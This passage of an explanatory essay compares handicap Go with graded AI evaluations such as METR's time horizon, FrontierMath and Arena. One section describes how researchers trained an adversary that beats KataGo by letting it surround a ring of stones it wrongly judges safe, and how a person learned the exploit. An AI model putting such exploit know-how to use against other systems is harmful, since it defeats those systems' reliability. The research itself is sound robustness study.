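after m moves. With six stones, the program plays as if White had 42 extra points at the start, 21 at move 100 and none from move 200. Computer estimates of what six stones are worth range from about 73 to 80 points, so the imaginary komi cancels only a little more than half the head start. Values between 4 and 14 points per stone made little difference.

This formula ignores how the game is going, so Baudiš also tried adjusting the komi during the search:

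1. After each batch of simulations, the program checks its winning rate.
2. If the rate is above 50%, it makes its task one point harder.
3. If the rate is below 45%, it makes its task one point easier, up to a limit of 30 points in its own favour.
4. If a handicap it has imposed on itself proves too large, it never returns to that value.

Near the end, the program stops giving itself imaginary points, so that it can recognise a lost game and resign.

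In even games against GNU Go, an older free program, this method raised Pachi's winning rate from 27.3% to 29%, well within the margin of error. Pachi with this method won between 54% and 59% of games against a version without dynamic komi, so the method may have helped a little in even games. The gains were clearer in handicap games, where both methods helped Pachi when it received stones, but only the second helped when it gave them.

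Many Faces of Go and the Japanese program Aya used similar methods. Part of the fall in handicaps between 2008 and 2012 may therefore reflect better use of the handicap stones rather than stronger play in general, though the match record can't show how much. The distortion seems to have been modest by 2014, at least for Crazy Stone, because its four-stone wins and its even games against Franz-Josef Dickhut suggest levels only about half a stone apart.

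### Networks that allow for komi

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network on games with a komi of 7.5, so its estimates were wrong for handicap games, where White normally receives half a point. The difference decides few games between people. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* found that a komi of 7.5 would have changed the winner in 5.33% of half-point-komi games on KGS. But a network with one fixed komi also can't support dynamic komi, which requires estimates of the winning chances at other values.

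The paper's network, built for the program CGI, estimates Black's winning chances at 41 komi values, from −12.5 to 27.5. One finished game can train all 41 estimates. If Black ends 3 points ahead on the board, the game counts as a win for Black at every komi below 3 and a loss at every komi above 3.

In one test position, the network gave Black a 68% chance of winning with a komi of 0.5, 51% with 4.5 and 42% with 5.5. The chance falls below 50% between the last two values, so the network estimated that Black was about 5 points ahead on the board, but Black finished 3 points ahead.

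CGI can use these estimates to set its dynamic komi, instead of changing it one point at a time. It finds the nearest komi at which the winning chance is between 45% and 55%, then moves part of the way there from the real komi. It moves almost the whole way at the start of the game, half the way around move 160, and only an eighth by move 250, when accurate play for the real result matters more.

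The researchers tested the new CGI as White against an older version, with one second per move and 250 games for each figure. They also tried a score-based method, which sets the komi from the average score of simulated games.

| Method | Even game | No komi | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | 80.8% | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Score-based | 80.0% | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
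| Based on the 41 estimates | 83.2% | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |

The score-based method left the winning rate in even games almost unchanged, but raised the break-even handicap from 2.0 stones to about 2.4. The exact size of this rise is uncertain because the figures for two and three stones have margins of about 6 percentage points. The doubling of wins at four stones is unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who used only handicap games would have concluded that CGI had gained almost half a stone, a gain that even games would not have shown.

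With an ordinary value network, the same score-based method won only 10.4% of four-stone games. The improvement therefore depended on a network that could evaluate positions at different komi values.

### SAI on the small board

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, replaced the long list of estimates with a curve. Their program, SAI, gives a player's chance of winning with x bonus points as

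P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board and β measures how certain the result is. Near the end of a game β is large, so a single point can move the chance of winning from near 0 to near 1. To learn both numbers, SAI sometimes restarted a practice game from the middle with a new komi that made the position even.

The researchers trained SAI on a 9 by 9 board, where one stone is a very large handicap. They matched three strong versions against a weaker one that they judged better than a strong amateur but below professional level. As White, the strong versions won about 97% of games with a komi of 7.5, but only about half when the komi fell to 0.5. When the weaker version received two handicap stones and the komi was 0.5, the strong versions lost almost every game. Raising the komi to 10.5 made the two-stone games roughly even.

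SAI also has a setting, λ, that gives the score more weight in its play. At λ = 0 it plays for the real result, and at λ = 1 it can aim at a score that would make the position even. When giving two stones with a komi of 6.5, two of the strong versions won less than 5% of games at λ = 0, but 12.0% and 22.5% at λ = 0.5. The third showed no noticeable change, and raising λ to 1 brought no further improvement.

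The same setting made SAI slightly worse at even games against an equal opponent. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowered its average winning rate from 69.2% to 61.8% as White and from 30.0% to 22.5% as Black. Against the weaker version, it fell by less than two percentage points. A setting can therefore improve a program's results at a large handicap while weakening it in even games.

The size of a win is also a poor guide to strength. Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, won all 200 of its games against SAI's weaker version. A strong SAI version set to seek higher scores won 194 of its 200. But when two amateur experts scored 20 games from each set, Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0.

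### KataGo's handicap settings

KataGo chooses moves for both a high winning chance and a good score, so it can prefer the higher-scoring of two moves even when both win or both lose. Very large leads add little to the score part, so it doesn't risk a won game for a huge margin. But keeping the score close does not help White find the complications most likely to make a weaker opponent go wrong.

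*KataGo new run*, a forum thread, describes an experimental version of KataGo that learned from practice games in which one side searched more than the other. The network received an input indicating which side it was playing. It learned to make the position messy when it had more search and to keep it simple when it had less. In high-handicap games, KataGo's official version began by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, but the experimental version did not.

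KataGo has a handicap setting that makes it evaluate positions as if its opponent searched less. In the 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo's estimated break-even handicap was 1.4 stones, with some of KataGo's special handicap features turned off. Turning those features on might have raised the handicap without making KataGo any stronger in an even game.

### How people give and receive stones

People also differ in how well they handle handicaps. White's best moves against an equal opponent may settle the board too quickly in a handicap game. White has to leave weak groups unresolved, start fights in several places, and play moves that are hard to answer correctly. Black can give up a few points to make a group safe, as long as the concessions total less than the head start.

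And's *useful or interesting facts* quotes a reviewer of HandTalk's 1996 version who could normally give a 4 kyu nine stones and another 100 points. On Wedd's scale, this would imply a level of 12.6, close to estimates of perfect play. Even allowing for some boasting, the handicap is much better evidence of skill at beating weaker players than of strength in even games.

Studying one opponent can matter even more. Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, played many games against HandTalk to find its weaknesses. Müller's game records include Gailly's wins while giving it 12, 13 and 14 stones. He won by 6 points at 13 stones and by 117 at 14, so the extra stone did not protect HandTalk from a much heavier loss.

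In July 1998, according to computer-go.info, Gailly gave HandTalk 17 stones and won. Wedd's formula puts the break-even level of that game between 21 and 22 kyu. HandTalk's 11-stone games against trainee professionals the previous November had put it between 5 and 6 kyu, almost level with Gailly. The two estimates are 16 stones apart. Gailly used the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that won the Ing prize, but his practice is probably the main reason for the gap.

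His skill was less useful against another program. The same list shows Gailly losing to Go++ in 2003 after giving it nine stones, although it also credits him with a 20-stone win over an earlier version. (The text beside the list names HandTalk as the loser of that game.)

The largest handicap came in August 1998, when Martin Müller gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones at the US Go Congress and won by 6 points. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) recounts how he scattered stones around the board to look for weaknesses, then started a complicated fight in one corner. By move 85, a black group there was in trouble. The program spent too many moves trying to rescue it and attacking Müller's stones in the centre. Müller later killed a second group by finding a hidden connection between two areas that each looked safe.

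Müller thought most of Many Faces of Go's moves were reasonable, but the program fought as if the game were even instead of playing slow, very safe moves. A stronger program would not necessarily have made better use of the handicap stones. Many Faces of Go was not a complete beginner either, since it won the 1998 Ing tournament a few months later.

Ingo Althoefer later offered €1,000 for the first program to repeat Müller's feat. It had to win at least three games out of five against the 1998 version while giving 29 stones. Nobody had claimed the prize when the offer closed at the end of 2020. By then free programs were much stronger than Müller in even games, but they may never have been entered, so the unclaimed prize doesn't show that they couldn't have won it.

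Even a short match can give an opponent useful information. In May 2019, SAI played five games on the small board against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur 7 dan of roughly professional strength. After each SAI win, the komi shifted 2 points in Oh's favor for the next game. SAI won the first three games, and Oh thought he would have won the third with 2 more points. In the fourth, he repeated his moves from the third until SAI changed course at move 16, and he went on to win. The extra 2 points and his experience from the third game both helped him, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

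### Average and worst-case strength

Gailly found HandTalk's weaknesses by hand. From 2022, researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave looked for KataGo's by training another program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed during the training. The adversary won nearly all its games, even when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than any human. But the adversary played normal Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

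In its best-known attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a closed ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and often doesn't defend it until it is too late. The resulting capture can be worth more than a large handicap.

One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won most of his games against a KataGo bot and beat it after giving it nine stones. Wedd's formula gives a break-even level between 3 and 4 kyu for a nine-stone game against an amateur 6 dan. Shin's match put KataGo at about 10.9, more than 13 stones higher.

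One result measures average strength, which is how well a program does against a normal range of opponents, and the other measures worst-case strength, which is how well it does against the opponent best able to exploit it. A single rating can't represent both, because no ranking from strongest to weakest fits all four of these results: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

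KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Researchers also tried a different type of neural network. In another defence, they trained KataGo to resist one adversary, trained a new adversary to find another weakness, and repeated the process. These defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries could still beat every version the researchers tested. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

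A few games against professionals mainly measure a program's average strength. To estimate its worst-case strength, organisers would have to let opponents practise against the exact version they will face, as Gailly could with HandTalk. The break-even handicap would then depend on how long the opponents had practised.

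## Graded difficulty against pass/fail benchmarks in AI evaluation

If a program wins too often with four handicap stones, the organisers can take one away. This can keep its win rate near 50%, where each game is most informative, and progress shows up as a change in the handicap. A fixed set of tasks cannot be adjusted this way, so AI researchers have built several graded measures. These last longer than fixed tests, but METR's time horizon, the best known of them, ran short of hard tasks in 2026.

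### How much one result can show

Suppose a system of ability a attempts a task of difficulty b. A standard model gives its chance of success as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

This is the Elo curve in a different unit, equal to about 174 Elo points. The tester knows b and wants to estimate a. A small rise in a raises P by P(1 − P) times as much, so the curve has a slope of P(1 − P). The result also depends on chance, and its variance is P(1 − P) too. Statisticians define the information in a result as the slope squared divided by the variance, which gives

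information = P(1 − P)

The table shows how quickly this falls as success becomes more certain. The last column converts each chance into a handicap error, using 200 Elo points per stone.

| Chance of success | Information | Tasks needed to match one at 50% | Error in the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 1 | none |
| 76% | 0.183 | 1.4 | 1 stone |
| 91% | 0.083 | 3 | 2 stones |
| 97.6% | 0.023 | 11 | 3.2 stones |
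| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 | 6 stones |

Very low chances of success are as uninformative as very high ones, since a test with a 2.4% chance of success provides the same amount of information as one with a 97.6% chance. But the difficulty doesn't have to be exactly right, since a game played one stone away from the break-even handicap still provides almost three-quarters of the maximum information.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

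FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

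| Model | Score | Information per problem, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 0.02 |

These are upper limits because the problems differ in difficulty, and a tester learns almost nothing more about a model from problems it always solves or never solves. The tier was most useful around GPT-5.4, and about half a year later it could hardly distinguish the leading models from one another.

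Even at its best, FrontierMath was a small test, with 48 problems. OpenAI, which paid for it, has access to 28 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI kept back. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, and with so few problems, a gap of 30 percentage points can occur by chance.

Other benchmarks saturated in the same month as Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. But the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness, the software through which the model sees the game and makes its moves. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* gives 62.7% with the standard interface. Changing the harness can therefore move the same model's score from near the test's most informative range to almost the maximum.

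Epoch's next mathematics test was instead too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. An AI must prove or disprove each one in the proof-checking language Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none.

Astra scored near the maximum on one test and near the minimum on the next, where the information per problem is about 0.03. If both sets measured the same ability on the curve above, the new problems would be about 1,250 Elo points harder, or six stones at 200 points each. The comparison is rough, because finding an answer that the problem's author already knows differs from settling an open conjecture. The new test leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it can't yet rank the four models that scored zero. A handicap scale would have offered several levels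 of difficulty between the two tests.

### What the argument gets right about Go

The best part of the argument is that a nine-stone game is as easy to arrange as a two-stone game. Nobody has to write new problems for a stronger program, because White supplies the difficulty by playing well.

Handicaps make Go a graded test only when organisers use them. AlphaGo Master played 60 games against professionals without giving handicap stones and won them all, a result about as uninformative as a score on a saturated benchmark.

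Even the right handicap can't make up for playing few games. Three games at exactly 50% carry 0.75 units of information, and seven carry 1.75. Tier 4 carried about 1 unit even when Astra scored 97.6%, because it had many more problems than these matches have games. By this measure, Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo was less precise than a saturated benchmark. At GPT-5.4's score, the same problems could have carried up to 11 units.

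A change in handicap shows progress only if the opponent stays the same. Equal changes in handicap don't represent equal progress, because each stone is worth more Elo at the highest levels of play. The handicap scale also measures only one skill.

Handicaps only delay saturation, because perfect play sets an upper limit, but the delay is long. A test at one fixed difficulty is reasonably informative while a program wins between 9% and 91% of its games, which covers a range of four stones at 200 Elo points each. Programs gained 0.7 stones a year from 1991 to 2015, and at that rate the test would last about six years. The handicap scale, by comparison, has been in use from Goliath's 17-stone wins in 1991 to KataGo's match in 2026.

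### METR's time horizon

The closest equivalent for general AI systems comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary benchmarks can't compare models as far apart in ability as GPT-2 and o1, because no single test is informative for both. They used the time a skilled person needs to complete a task as a common scale of difficulty.

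METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and a program checks most of the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, with its chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
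4. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α measures the model's ability, and β sets how fast its chances fall each time the tasks double in length. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and each doubling halves its odds. It then succeeds at 67% of two-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The AI itself may finish much faster than the person, since the horizon measures difficulty rather than working time.

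Each doubling of the task length corresponds to one handicap stone. In this example it is worth 120 Elo points, about as much as a stone at amateur level. The people who were timed on the tasks correspond to the professional, but they don't compete with the model. Their times stay fixed, so unlike Shin they can't improve between tests.

But METR timed different people on different tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this. If all the times were wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend itself could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look too short.

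Doublings of METR's time horizon also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a curve that could bend instead of the straight line METR assumes, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks within that range were hardly more difficult for AIs. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

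METR's graph may still be a good record of AI ability, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons.

Repeated attempts at one task also add less information than repeated games of Go. If METR's curve accounted for everything except chance, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because a model can score 50% on a group of tasks without having a 50% chance on many of them, six attempts at one task are less informative than one attempt at each of six different tasks.

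High reliability is even harder to measure. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of those tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### When METR ran short of hard tasks

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Changing the tasks also shortened the measured doubling time of horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

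Within a few weeks, METR (2026) called the larger suite nearly saturated in its February progress report, after measuring Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how the estimates became less precise as models approached the end of the scale. The last column gives the number of doublings between the lower and upper limits.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.0 |
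| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and does not take the 12 hours literally. At one doubling every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

The upper limit is especially high because it depends on failures. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same point with the information argument, since tasks near a 50% success rate matter most for the estimate and the suite had few tasks that long. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

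With so few useful tasks left, small decisions in the analysis began to affect the estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. According to METR, allowing for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by another 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

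On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian record the model as the last point in that series. The scale had no theoretical limit, since human projects can take years, but METR had run out of suitable tasks.

A new version with much longer tasks followed on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is about one human working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

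Each extension of METR's task-length scale will take more work than the last, while adding a handicap stone in Go takes no extra work. METR typically had about four people attempt a task, so timing one 40-hour task takes around 160 hours of skilled work, and an 80-hour task takes twice as much. METR can use estimates instead, but then the scale depends more on guesses at its upper end, where it most needs extending.

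Longer tasks also don't test every kind of ability. The November update included open-ended work in which success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and is little evidence of how they would do at other kinds of work. In earlier tests on understanding videos, METR found that the time a task took people hardly predicted whether an AI could do it, so human time could not be used to grade difficulty there.

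### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch avoids the need for human times by connecting benchmarks to one another. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. The expected score of a model with capability C is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

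where D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a harder one has a difficulty of 4, and s is 1 for both. A model that scores 98% on the easy one has a capability of about 3.9, so it should score about 47% on the hard one. The easy benchmark is saturated for this model, while the hard one is close to its most informative point. Models with middling scores on both benchmarks make it possible to estimate the difference in difficulty, much as a chain of opponents makes it possible to compare two Go players who have never met.

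A harder benchmark works like an extra step in the handicap, but no professional player serves as the reference, because models and benchmarks are calibrated against each other. This lets the index outlast any one test. For Nguyen and Fithian, the drawback is that the number is harder to interpret, since a point on the index has no meaning like "one hour of human work". The index can't rank the best models when no benchmark separates them. It also becomes unreliable when a new test is so hard that almost every model scores zero, which would make FrontierMath Erdős a weak addition for now.

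GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index, according to MindStudio. But the scores in such an index must come from comparable conditions. On the curve with s = 1, the difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results corresponds to about 1,100 Elo points. An index that relied heavily on that test could show either a large jump or almost none, depending on the harness.

Researchers also use these indices to measure whether progress is speeding up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on AECI, a capability index used by Anthropic, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*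 (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

A claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A higher score may show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

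Progress in Go accelerated in AlphaGo's year whether it is measured in handicap stones or Elo points, but the size of the acceleration depends on the unit. Progress that year was about 3.6 times as fast as from 2008 to 2013 in stones, and about seven times as fast in Elo points. People using a capability index have even less reason to prefer one unit, since the index has no equivalent of the 14 points that a handicap stone is worth.

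Forecasters have also converted index scores into METR horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these estimates with internal findings from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Naam blames the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can score. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but some requests in real work may also be impossible. If more than 20% were, no model could have an 80% horizon above zero. The comparison is good evidence that the scale doesn't carry over to everyday work, but weaker evidence of how far off it is.

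### Rating models against each other

Another approach is to compare two models directly. On Arena, a website originally called Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A formula like Elo's turns the votes into ratings. Each model is compared with other models instead of a professional player, and the choice of opponent sets the difficulty because there are no handicap stones.

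A leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers has no maximum score. A better model gets a higher rating, and matching it with other strong models keeps its win rate close to 50%. The main weakness is the reliance on visitors' judgment, because both answers to an easy request may be good enough that the vote depends on style or chance.

Suppose a fraction g of visitors vote at random and the others follow the usual curve. For two equally good models, the information in each vote is

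0.25 × (1 − g)²

If half of Arena's visitors vote at random, the information each vote gives about the rating gap between two evenly matched models falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, a quarter of what it was, though the results stay near 50%. The ratings therefore stop distinguishing between models when people can no longer tell which answer is better, possibly long before the models stop improving. A Go game near the break-even handicap doesn't have this problem, because the rules decide the winner. A gap of 100 points on Arena can also mean that visitors prefer one model's manner, and no vote connects the ratings to human ability.

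### Language models at chess and Go

Chess and Go programs can serve as opponents for language models. They don't tire or learn, and they don't have to be paid. The LLM Chess project first tests models against an opponent that moves at random, then tests the best of them against the chess program Dragon at a chosen skill level. The skill setting adjusts the difficulty, as handicap stones do in a game against a professional. If a model scored near 50% over 300 games, a tester could measure its rating to within about 40 Elo points. No match against a professional has come close to that precision.

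The chess scale also has limits at both ends. Stockfish, a leading free chess program, has a setting that limits its play to a rating between 1320 and 3190. A model rated below 1320 would need an easier opponent, such as one that moves partly at random. The top of the scale leaves ample room for models to improve, since the full program is far stronger than any human.

The bigger difficulty is interpreting the rating. A weakened program often mixes excellent moves with deliberate blunders, so a model rated 1500 against it may not be rated 1500 against people. A language model that writes its moves as text can also lose by naming an illegal one. Its rating then partly measures how reliably it follows the rules, and the tester can raise the rating by listing the legal moves. A model can also be excellent at mathematics or programming and still play chess badly, so a chess rating can't replace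 a general measure of ability.

Go offers finer control over difficulty. KataGo can give a language model any number of handicap stones, and since 2024 it has had a network that imitates human players of a chosen rank, from 20 kyu to 9 dan. A tester could start with the network imitating a beginner, raise its rank until the model won half its games, and then move on to full-strength KataGo with handicap stones. Some models would need to play both kinds of game to link the two parts of the scale, because a nine-stone game against KataGo and an even game against an imitated amateur test different things.

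### Chess with missing pieces

Handicap Go most closely resembles chess at material odds, in which the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece. In January 2016, the program Komodo played four games against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, each with a different handicap. Nakamura drew three and lost one. More recently, the developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, trained special versions to start without a knight, a rook or a queen. The knight version has beaten grandmasters in fast games.

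In chess, the missing piece corresponds to the handicap stone in Go, and the grandmaster to the professional. The steps are much coarser than in Go. By the traditional count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so the strength of a program that can give a knight but not a rook could fall anywhere in a wide range. Organisers can combine pieces and pawns, but these values describe normal positions and don't add up reliably at the start of a game. Draws are also a problem, because a cautious grandmaster can use the extra piece to make the game safe and settle for half a point.

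Leela needed special training for the same reason that Go programs needed dynamic komi. An ordinary chess program playing without a knight evaluates its position as losing against perfect replies, and it may choose moves that delay defeat without making it less likely. A person with an extra knight wants to exchange pieces because the knight matters more when fewer pieces remain. Leela's odds versions learned to avoid these exchanges and keep the position complicated.

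A queen is the largest single piece Leela can give, and beyond that the organisers have to remove several pieces. They can make Leela's task harder in smaller steps by giving the human more time. A record of these matches would therefore need to list the time limits as well as the pieces removed.
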